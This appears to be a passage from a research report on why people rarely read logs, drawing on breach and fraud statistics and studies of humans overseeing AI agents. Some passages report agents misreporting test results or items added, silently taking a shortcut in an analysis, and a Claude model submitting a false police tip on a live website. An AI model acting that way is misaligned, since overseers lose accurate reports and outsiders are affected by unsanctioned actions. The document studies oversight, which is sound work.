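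The American telecoms company Verizon also investigates data breaches for other organisations, and its 2008 report covers hundreds of breaches from a four-year period. Its investigators judged that 82% of the victims could have discovered the breach themselves if they had analysed their existing event records more diligently. Event monitoring or log analysis contributed to the discovery in only 4% of cases. A third party told the victim about the breach in 70% of cases, and employees noticed something during their ordinary work in 12%.

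The proportion of victims with evidence in their logs was about the same two years later. Krebs on Security (2010), a news site about computer crime, put it at 86% for the previous year's breaches. Bryan Sartin, a co-author of the Verizon report, told the site that in most cases "the data was all there, they just weren't looking at it". Verizon had also seen companies rush to install a software fix by the end of the week, though they had not looked at their logs for months.

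The 82% and 86% figures are judgements made with hindsight. An investigator who arrives after a breach knows that it happened and roughly which machines to examine, whereas the victim's staff would have had to pick out the same lines from everything else in the log. Verizon also sells security services, so it has some interest in concluding that victims could have done better. And a log can record an entire theft without giving anyone time to prevent it, if the data leaves within minutes.

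The 4% figure is more reliable because it describes what happened. If anything, it overstates how often a person found a breach by reading logs, since it includes alerts from monitoring software.

Verizon concluded that most organisations had the technology and the people but no fixed routine for collecting log data, analysing it and reporting anything odd. It rejected two other explanations, that victims lacked the right tools and that the tools did not work.

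Third parties found so many of these breaches partly because 84% of cases involved payment card data, and banks look for fraudulent card payments. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report 2012* notes that breaches of some other kinds of data are harder to discover, because no fraud detection system alerts the victim.

The 2012 report covered 855 breaches. In 85% of them, the attackers got in within minutes, but more than half of the victims took months or longer to find out. Larger organisations did only slightly better. Verizon saw no real improvement on earlier years.

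### Who discovers intrusions today

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, carried out in 2025. The victim organisation detected the intrusion first in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside body notified the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time.

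*M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the rise to organisations' better view of their own systems (Kutscher, 2026). Internal detection includes employees who notice a computer behaving oddly, so the 52% should not be compared with Verizon's 4%. The closest equivalent in Verizon's 2008 report is 25%, but the two firms had different clients.

The median intrusion in Mandiant's cases lasted 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, an especially stealthy program, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so they no longer have a record of the break-in when they discover such an intruder. Keeping logs for six months, as the EU's AI Act requires, would preserve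 that record in the typical espionage case but not in the average BRICKSTORM case. Some intruders also wipe the logs, so Mandiant recommends sending a copy to separate storage immediately.

Reading the logs may sometimes be too slow to help. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

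Verizon's recent figures are a weaker measure of victims' vigilance than its early ones. In its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, disclosure by the attackers accounted for 96% of discoveries, largely because ransomware gangs publish their victims' names and Verizon uses those posts as a source. Among 248 breaches that came to light in other ways, the median time to discovery was 24 days, compared with 30 in a smaller sample two years earlier. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches but lists no section on how victims discovered them.

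IBM's 2026 average is far longer, at 247 days, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. It is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, and it includes the time needed to contain the breach. It also comes from a different group of victims, so it does not contradict Mandiant's 14 days.

### Frauds inside organisations

Company accounts have had paid readers for much longer than security logs. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Examiners who had investigated the cases reported how each one first came to light:

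| Method of discovery | Share of cases | Median duration of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| External audit | About 2% | 18 months |

Tips are the largest source, but the other five methods in the table, which all involve checking records to some extent, add up to about 40%. That is much higher than the 4% in Verizon's early breaches. The most likely reason is that auditors and managers have a duty to check records, though fraud and hacking also leave different kinds of evidence.

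A check can be in place and still do little against a particular kind of harm. At the time of the fraud, 83% of the victims had outside auditors examining their financial statements, yet those auditors were the first to detect only about one fraud in fifty. Auditors mainly test whether the accounts as a whole are fair, and the median fraud cost $104,000, which is too little to noticeably change a large company's accounts. Employers who rely on a yearly audit of an agent's logs could likewise miss harm if the auditor only confirms that the logs are complete.

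Account reconciliation is closer to what the traveller in Lisbon would have to do. An accountant compares two records that should agree, such as the company's books and its bank statement, and looks into any difference. Reconciliation exposed few frauds, but those had lasted eight months, compared with 18 months for the ones that external auditors found. The type of fraud may explain part of the gap, since a missing payment is easier to find this way than a bribe.

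Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. A customer who paid an invoice knows that the money should have reached the company, just as the traveller knows what the agent was meant to book. Some employees probably noticed the fraud while handling a record, so a tip does not prove that the records were useless. Tips also depend on someone willing to receive them. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal way to report suspicions and 17 months in those without.

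### Target: alerts before the data left

In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the theft in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), largely from press reports and published expert analysis.

The thieves got into Target's network on 12 November with login details stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor. Over the next two weeks they put software on the tills to copy customers' card numbers. On 30 November they installed a second program to move the numbers out of the company, and Target's monitoring system raised an alert. On 2 December they installed an updated version, the system raised more alerts, and the card numbers began to leave the company.

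Target therefore had about two days to prevent the loss. Its antivirus software had also flagged the same server around 28 November. The monitoring system could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. The company learned of the theft only when the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December, and it removed most of the malicious software three days later.

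Target's security software detected the malware, but staff did not understand the threat or act on it. Target later told reporters that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the alert gave the program only a generic name, "malware.binary". An analyst could tell from that name that a suspicious file had arrived, but not that it was about to export customers' card numbers.

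Organisations also leave known problems unfixed even when they understand them well. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the software flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

### The State Department: a log that someone had prepared to read

In the spring of 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major incidents, reported on the breach in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

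The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has signed in. Microsoft's systems accepted the tokens, so each step looked routine, with no failures or wrong passwords.

One log, which recorded every time a person or program opened a message in a mailbox, did hold useful evidence. Microsoft supplied it only to customers with a more expensive licence, which the State Department had bought. The department's security staff had also written their own alert rule for the log, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, describes how staff can run such a check by establishing which applications normally open the mail and then looking for any others.

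The department's security team noticed unusual access on 15 June. The rule produced several alerts the next day, and the team contacted Microsoft. The team investigated even though the rule had raised false alarms before and the activity could have been legitimate.

Microsoft had not detected the intrusion itself. Customers on the standard licence could not have found the same evidence because they did not have the log. Microsoft later agreed to give them the log too.

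This is the clearest success among the four cases. Reading the log ended the theft and alerted the other victims, but by then the hackers had been in some mailboxes for about a month and had taken roughly 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### 1.1.1.1: a log that anyone could read

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, normally record each one in public logs that nobody can alter without detection. The owner of a web address can search these logs for certificates it never requested.

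Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a widely used service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps computers find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs as intended, but Cloudflare found out about them from a post on a public mailing list on 3 September 2025, about 18 months after the first was issued.

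In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare described failures in its own monitoring of new certificates. It offers customers alerts about new certificates, but its own system did not raise them for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. The company also managed too many names for staff to keep up with manual review, and it did not filter the alerts adequately. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

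Fina said that it had issued the certificates by mistake during internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The case is still a strong test of openness, because the log was complete, tamper-resistant and free to search. Cloudflare had the expertise and the most reason to search it, but an outsider found the certificates first.

### Philadelphia: an agent's own false report

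In the fourth case, an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

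Those two months include both detection and reporting, so they do not show how long the evidence went unnoticed. Anthropic later identified the model and what it had done, which suggests a usable record had survived.

The police system had marked the tip as spam, which limited the damage but also made a complaint less likely. Many frauds and breaches come to light through complaints from outsiders. When an agent's mistake causes no visible trouble for anyone else, its discovery depends much more on the people who hold the log.

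Anthropic called the impact of these incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat without requiring people to review logs faster.

### Why the State Department looked

State Department staff had decided in advance what would count as suspicious. Cloudflare had similar information but no working alert for numerical addresses, so someone would have had to think to search for 1.1.1.1. Target's software had a rule for recognising suspicious files, but the alert did not show the analyst how serious the threat was. Setting a rule in advance seems to help most when the rule describes a specific departure from normal, such as an unfamiliar application opening diplomats' mail.

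A rule also changes the break-even calculation, because the lines it flags are much more likely than the rest to matter. An analyst could never justify reading the whole log, but checking only the alerts can be worth the money. Suppose one alert in 200 is real, each takes two hours to check at $60 an hour, and the analyst recognises half of the real intrusions. Checking every alert then pays if catching an intrusion saves more than $48,000.

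Someone also has to be responsible for responding to the alert. The State Department's security team received it, investigated it and knew whom to call at Microsoft. Having a responsible team is not enough, since Target had a security team too, but without one even a good warning can be missed. Cloudflare's timeline lists two reports about the certificates, made through its programme for outside researchers, that staff had misclassified before they saw the mailing list.

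Many analysts say they start to dismiss alerts when they receive too many. State Department staff had seen false alarms from their rule, but evidently not enough to make them stop investigating. Cloudflare had so many false alarms that it left some alerts turned off.

Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions decide the outcome, and the State Department may have had better analysts. But the cases are consistent with each other, and they suggest that it would have helped the traveller in Lisbon to ask for a warning about any booking without free cancellation. That rule would work only if the log recorded the cancellation terms, just as the State Department's rule depended on a log that standard customers didn't have.

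### Harm that never enters the count

All of these figures cover only harm that somebody discovered, so they can understate or overstate how often log review works. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person obtained data. If a reviewer spots an intruder in the log and shuts them out before that happens, the breach statistics omit a success of log review. They also omit intrusions that nobody ever notices, which are failures of log review.

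An invented example shows how much this can matter. Attackers break into 1,000 organisations, and log reviewers stop 200 of the intrusions before any data leave. Of the other 800, 500 come to light, 20 of them through logs. The published share is 20 in 500, or 4%, although log review exposed 220 of the 1,000 intrusions, or 22%. In a second case, attackers break into 2,000 organisations and reviewers stop none of the intrusions early. Again 500 come to light, 20 of them through logs. The published share is still 4%, but log review exposed only 1% of all the intrusions.

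The times to discovery have the same weakness. Mandiant's median of 14 days excludes intruders who are still undetected, however long they have been there. ACFE likewise accepts that its cases do not represent all fraud. It reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, but investigators looked for those signs after they knew who was guilty. Without a similar check on honest colleagues, we cannot tell how useful the signs would have been beforehand.

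The agent errors missing from the record are probably those that people usually don't complain about, such as booking a non-refundable room, rather than disasters like a deleted database. A company could estimate how many such errors it is missing by having someone review a random sample of logs, including logs of tasks that seemed to go well. If a reviewer who caught every error checked 300 logs and found no harmful errors, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If the reviewer caught only 39% of errors, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did, the same result would show only that the rate was probably below about 2.6%.

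## Interviews and surveys of people who are supposed to review

Inquiries into breaches can show that a log contained a warning and that nobody acted on it, but they often can't explain why. To find out, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who are supposed to review logs, and in a few cases watched them work.

### Why developers rarely watch an agent work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 people who build software with agents. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. They did much of their oversight before the agent started, by drafting a plan with it, splitting the work into small tasks or listing things it must never delete. During a task, they mostly left the agent alone. They rarely looked at its action log or reasoning, and only glanced at it when they did.

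The researchers think this is mainly because the tasks were small. Developers working on commercial software usually gave an agent jobs that it finished in about a minute or less, so they had little to gain from watching it work when they could soon check the result.

Two participants also found that correcting an agent midway was unreliable. One had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If restarting is the only remedy, watching the agent saves only the time it would otherwise have wasted, unless it is about to do something irreversible.

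Several developers looked for crude signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This may explain how people who rarely watch an agent can still interrupt it often, as Anthropic found experienced Claude Code users do.

People now leave agents to work for longer than they did when the interviews took place, in July and August 2025. A few participants already had tasks that ran for 15 to 25 minutes. For tasks that long, there is less reason to say that watching is unnecessary because the result arrives so soon.

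### Four shortcuts for checking finished work

The developers talked most about post hoc review, which they found slow. One compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. The developers also had to repeat the review after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts the developers used to keep this work manageable.

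The first was to check the plan and assume that the agent had followed it. One developer looked only at the plan and the end result, did not care what the agent did in between, and said, "That's what everyone does." But the Lisbon booking showed that a good plan is weak evidence of what the agent did.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs the code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one, so test results are much quicker to read than the code. One participant argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But such tests are hard to write. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, had all passed the automatic checks.

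One developer asked the agent to run the tests and show the results. If the agent only summarises the results, the developer is relying on its closing report. Tang and colleagues found in their study of developers' objections that agents sometimes misreport test results.

A third shortcut was to skim the work for anything odd. One developer looked over the names and inputs of the new functions and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. He also compared the agent's explanation with its actions and was satisfied if they matched. This kind of check can catch a missing file or an agent whose actions differ from its explanation. It would not catch an agent that wrote "choosing the cheapest room available" and then booked the Saver rate, because the explanation matches the action even though both conflict with the request.

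Developers tended to trust the agent when the material was unfamiliar. One said they usually had no choice but to trust the model when working with a code library they had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but he had little basis for recognising a mistake.

A third participant gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when their results matched. Matching results are useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but they are misleading if both agents get an ambiguous instruction wrong in the same way.

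Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The break-even rule largely supports this view. Reading code in an unfamiliar language takes as much effort as any other reading and catches few errors, so it is often a poor use of time. But a reviewer's low detection rate does not make the code safer, and a colleague who knew Go could have found more errors with the same effort.

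### The developer who reads every line

One participant took none of these shortcuts with important code that forms part of a larger system. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," he said. Colleagues make decisions in meetings that rely on him knowing exactly how the code works, so he considers it a serious problem not to know what a line does.

For him, reading is worthwhile even when it reveals no error. The break-even rule counts only the losses that reading avoids, so it needs another term:

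p × d × L + v > c

Here v is the value of understanding the work, whether or not it contains a mistake. Suppose a log takes five minutes to read, at a cost of $2.46, and an error would cost $100. If there is a 1% chance of an error and the reader would catch it 30% of the time, looking for errors saves only 30 cents on average. Reading the log is still worthwhile if v is more than $2.16, as it easily could be for someone who has to explain the work to colleagues the next day. The traveller to Lisbon gains almost nothing from understanding the work, because nobody will ask how the agent chose the hotel.

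Other participants were more relaxed when less depended on the code. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. The contrast suggests that people read more carefully when others rely on their understanding of the work, although the interviewers had only the participants' own accounts of how much they read. The careful developer was also describing reading the finished code, not the agent's log.

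All 17 participants used agents regularly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. That seems likely for the same kind of work, but checking a hotel booking requires much less technical knowledge than checking a large software project.

### What observers noticed

Watching people work avoids some of the problems of asking them about their habits. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers whose experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten. Each engineer asked a coding agent called Cline to write a script that would find an Excel file containing a "dashboard" sheet and copy data from it into a new workbook.

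The engineers were most attentive at the start. Three read the conversation and the plan carefully, while the fourth skimmed to save time. Once Cline began producing code, two looked away from the laptop until Cline gave a result or asked a question. Another, faced with a screen full of text, made the remark that became the paper's title. When the new workbook looked right, the engineers treated the task as finished.

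The researchers then took away access to the code and asked questions about it. Nobody could say how many functions the script contained, though even a careful reader might not count them. Only two of the four understood what the first function did, which is better evidence of how closely they had read the code.

Having a researcher in the room probably made the engineers more attentive than usual, so they may read even less when alone. The study didn't include planted errors, so it can't show whether inattention did any harm. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave Cline clearer instructions until they disappeared. Catalan and colleagues suggest that engineers start with the easiest check and look deeper only if it fails.

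*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society, describes an error that would have passed such a check. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents handle routine analysis. One task used video of fruit flies to compare their walking speeds with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them.

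That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the range the laboratory accepted, but the method was still wrong. For example, if three flies walk at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second, the average is 10, which is also the middle fly's speed. If the fastest walks at 18 instead, the average is 12, but the middle fly's speed is still 10.

The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. This is the clearest case in these studies of a record showing an error that the result hid, much as the Lisbon log does. But reviewing the agent's steps was part of the team's job of evaluating agents, and a biologist who just wanted the flies' speeds would have had less reason to look.

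The project's lead researcher also used quick visual checks, but based them on knowledge of the subject. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the two lines on a graph of leg positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check can miss subtler mistakes. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

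Full records can also be so long that few people would read them to check a short answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents with the names of two cities. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Passi and Singh argue that organisations often make users responsible for oversight without giving them the time, knowledge or authority to do it. Passi also co-wrote the study of 17 developers, so the two works do not support that argument independently, although the laboratory observations are separate evidence.

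### What users know about their own records

Peng and Li interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw. Some had little technical knowledge, and some had never used such an agent. Twelve sensed that it could be risky but could not explain what one of its "skills", or add-ons, could do. Some realized that the agent might read their documents but not that it might change system settings or leave a program running in the background. One had assumed that it would keep stopping to ask.

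These gaps would make a log harder to use. A reader who doesn't know that an agent can leave a program running has no reason to look for the line that starts one, and may not understand it when it appears.

Interviewees also tended to judge a skill by its popularity, a polished tutorial or a friend's recommendation. Few said they would regularly inspect its code, and one would trust the source unless something already looked suspicious. Yet interviewees wanted a detailed account of what the agent had done, so Peng and Li built a prototype to display one. These findings are consistent if interviewees want the record mainly for when something goes wrong.

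Smart speakers allow a closer look at the difference between wanting a record and opening it, because Amazon and Google have long kept a history of each owner's requests. Owners can play the recordings and delete them. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 owners about this history:

| What owners reported | Number | Share of all owners |
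|---|---|---|
| Knew the review page existed | 51 | 44% |
| Had reviewed their history at least once | 37 | 32% |
| Reviewed it regularly | 3 | 3% |
| Had ever deleted a recording | 9 | 8% |

(The counts follow from the percentages in the paper. Its summary says that only a quarter had reviewed their history, which does not match its own table.)

The largest group, 65 of the 116, dropped out at the first step because they did not know the page existed. Similarly, YouGov found that about 41% of smart-speaker owners knew they could access their recordings. Companies could therefore get more people to read a record by telling them it exists, though most people probably still would not read it regularly.

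Owners who had looked at the record were usually curious or wanted to know why the speaker had misunderstood them. A few had opened the page by accident. Evidently people may check the record when they see a failure, but the traveller in Lisbon didn't see one.

Malkin and colleagues also played owners up to five of their own recordings, chosen at random. Although only 8% had ever deleted a recording, 45% said they would delete at least one of those they heard. More than 10% of the recordings were accidental captures of sounds such as noise, television or speech not meant for the device. One parent was "kind of shocked" to hear their son's voice.

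This is good evidence that people may leave a record unread even when it contains something they would want to change. It is less clear how many would have acted, since saying you would delete a recording takes no effort, and 55% did not want to delete any. The researchers recruited people online who were willing to install a browser extension, which may have excluded those most worried about privacy. Owners also had no money at stake, so they may have had less reason to look than someone whose agent makes purchases.

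### People whose job is to look

Security analysts have a stronger reason to review records because they are paid to. They work in security operations centres, where software collects logs and raises alarms for them to investigate. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres.

The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Other estimates varied widely. One survey participant reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Of the 20 survey participants, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

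Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a false alarm. Analysts distinguished an alarm with no real event behind it from a "benign trigger", where the software correctly detects something that is legitimate. One customer sold a kind of table whose name matched a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't turn the rule off because it also detected real attacks. A warning about non-refundable hotel rooms would have the same problem if the traveller had knowingly chosen one.

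These alarms were slow to resolve because analysts lacked context. One team investigating a surge of unusual network traffic asked the networking staff at the next desks, who didn't know what it was. It came from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned. Another analyst had learned to check customers' working hours after treating a quiet Friday as suspicious. Users reviewing their own agents have an advantage because they know what they asked for and what else they were doing that day.

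Analysts also lost respect for alarms that came with no explanation of why they had fired. They had more confidence in rules they had written for a particular organisation, such as the State Department's rule for unusual access to email. These reasons help explain why paid staff can dismiss warnings they have opened.

Being responsible for the outcome did not always improve analysts' judgement. Some analysts monitored networks for outside customers and worried about fines or appearing incompetent. According to one engineer, most were afraid not to report a suspicious alarm, so they reported many to be safe. This reduces the risk that a real attack goes unreported but leaves the customer with more alarms to sort through.

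Interviews can also give conflicting answers. Alahmadi and colleagues note that *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. The different meanings of "false" may explain some of the conflict. Answers also depend on who is interviewed, since Kokulu and colleagues found disagreements between managers and their analysts.

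### How far to trust what people say about reading

Surveys about privacy policies let researchers compare what people say with what they do. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 9% of American adults said they always read a privacy policy before agreeing to it, and another 13% said they often did. MediaPost's *Many Americans Still Don't Know What Companies Do With Their Data* reports that in Pew's 2023 survey, 56% said they frequently clicked "agree" without reading, 22% said they sometimes did, and 18% said they rarely or never did. About 69% saw the policies as something to get past.

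PetaPixel's *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign* (2026) gives a newer figure, from a commercial survey of 1,000 Americans. But the surveys used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether reading has increased or declined.

In 2019, 22% of survey respondents said they read privacy policies always or often. Measured readership is usually much lower. In browsing data from 2007, only one or two software shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence. That data covers licences rather than privacy policies and is more than a decade older than the surveys, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

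The NameDrop experiments suggest another explanation. About 26% of the students and 22% of the older adults opened the privacy policy, which is close to the rates people reported to Pew. But those who opened it spent an average of little more than a minute on it, even though it was long. People who say they read policies may be honestly describing a quick look, and an employee who reports checking an agent's log could be too.

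People may also exaggerate how much they read because they think they ought to. Axios' *Privacy policies are read by an aging few* (2019) reports a poll in which 87% called it important to understand a company's privacy policy before signing up. According to SurveyMonkey, which ran the poll with Axios, 53% of this group still accepted terms unread every time or most of the time, compared with 83% of those who called it unimportant. People who value understanding may read more, or they may be more reluctant to admit that they don't.

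People have less to gain from admitting that they didn't read something than from claiming that they did, so the admission is usually more credible. The developers who said they only glanced at an agent's actions are therefore more convincing than the one who said he read every line, although he may well have been telling the truth.

People's explanations for their choices may also be unreliable. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms and explained their decisions. They correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification.

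This result does not show that the developers were wrong about their own reasons, because explaining a technical judgement is different from explaining a habit. But someone who says that checking the plan is enough may also have been tired or in a hurry. Catalan and colleagues intend to use eye tracking in later work, which would measure how long people look at each part of the screen without relying on their memory, but not whether they understood what they saw.

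## Trials of different ways to show the log

Developers and analysts complained in interviews that records of an agent's work were long and hard to follow, so a better display might help them catch more errors. Several research teams have tested this by showing people finished tasks in different displays. The researchers told participants to review the work, so these trials measure how well people detect errors once they are reading, but not whether they would open a log without being told to.

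### Errors in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that works in a web browser. Its screen lists every action in text beside regular screenshots, with a summary after each group of actions.

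In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine attempts, and collecting tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. The hardest task was working out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer.

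In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Only two users noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

These are failure rates for the person and the agent together, so they don't measure how often people noticed the agent's mistakes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the basket held only two. The trace was the agent's own account, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error, but checking the basket would have. Another participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but carried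 on, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

People also disagreed about what counted as an error. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. One person who received five of the six tuna recipes thought that was probably good enough. A display can't mark every error automatically if users have different standards.

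### Why a reasonable process misled people

The researchers then designed three shorter summaries of a trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to supporting screenshots. The checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

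Twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, judged two wrong answers and one correct answer with each design:

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Linked citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. The flowchart encouraged this reasoning because it showed which steps the agent took, but the error could be in how the agent carried out a step. A flowchart of the Lisbon errand would show the agent searching for flights, paying the airline, searching for hotels, paying the hotel and forwarding the confirmations. A traveller would have taken the same steps, and the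 box for the hotel search would not show the change of rate.

A process that looks reasonable is weak evidence of a correct answer because faulty runs often look reasonable too. If 90% of correct runs and 80% of faulty runs looked reasonable in a flowchart, a reader who initially gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 53% after seeing a reasonable process (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). These figures are invented, but participants seem to have treated a reasonable-looking process as much stronger evidence than it was.

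Seeing sources could mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Such evidence doesn't help readers check a criterion they have forgotten, as a traveller might forget asking for free cancellation. People may have done better with the checklist because it lists the criteria.

However, each design came with its own tasks, so the checklist may have had the easiest errors. The gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements (9 of 23 against 15 of 23). People also took longest with the checklist and went back to the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart. The extra time and the use of the trace may explain some of the checklist's success.

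### More confidence but no more errors caught

For the last study, the researchers combined the most promising features in a new display. They placed the checklist beside the full trace, highlighted the relevant evidence, and linked each requirement and assumption to it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the ordinary Magentic-UI display and four with the new one. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display (35 of 48 judgements correct) and 77% with the new one (37 of 48).

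This small gain did not come from catching errors. The counts below are calculated from the published averages and percentages. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's judgement | Ordinary display: number | Average confidence | New display: number | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
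| Accepted a correct answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so feeling unsure was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 11 missed errors with each display, but it suggests that someone who double-checks only when unsure could catch fewer errors with the new display.

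The green ticks may have been part of the problem, because the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, a reader could confirm the sum was right without noticing that one of the prices was a guess.

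Dissanayake and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their programming experiment. People who missed silent defects had often run general checks that could not have revealed them, and some had seen evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Running a check can therefore make people feel careful even when it doesn't test the part that is wrong.

Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average, down from 271. By the break-even rule, quicker reading makes more logs worth opening even if readers catch no more errors. The trial may have understated the display's benefit, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

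### Where a diagram helped

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, found a much larger effect. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed 203 developers about approving actions.) Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns a finished task into a diagram, with boxes for the steps and arrows showing where each step's output went. Users can open a box to see the step's input and output, and can rerun it.

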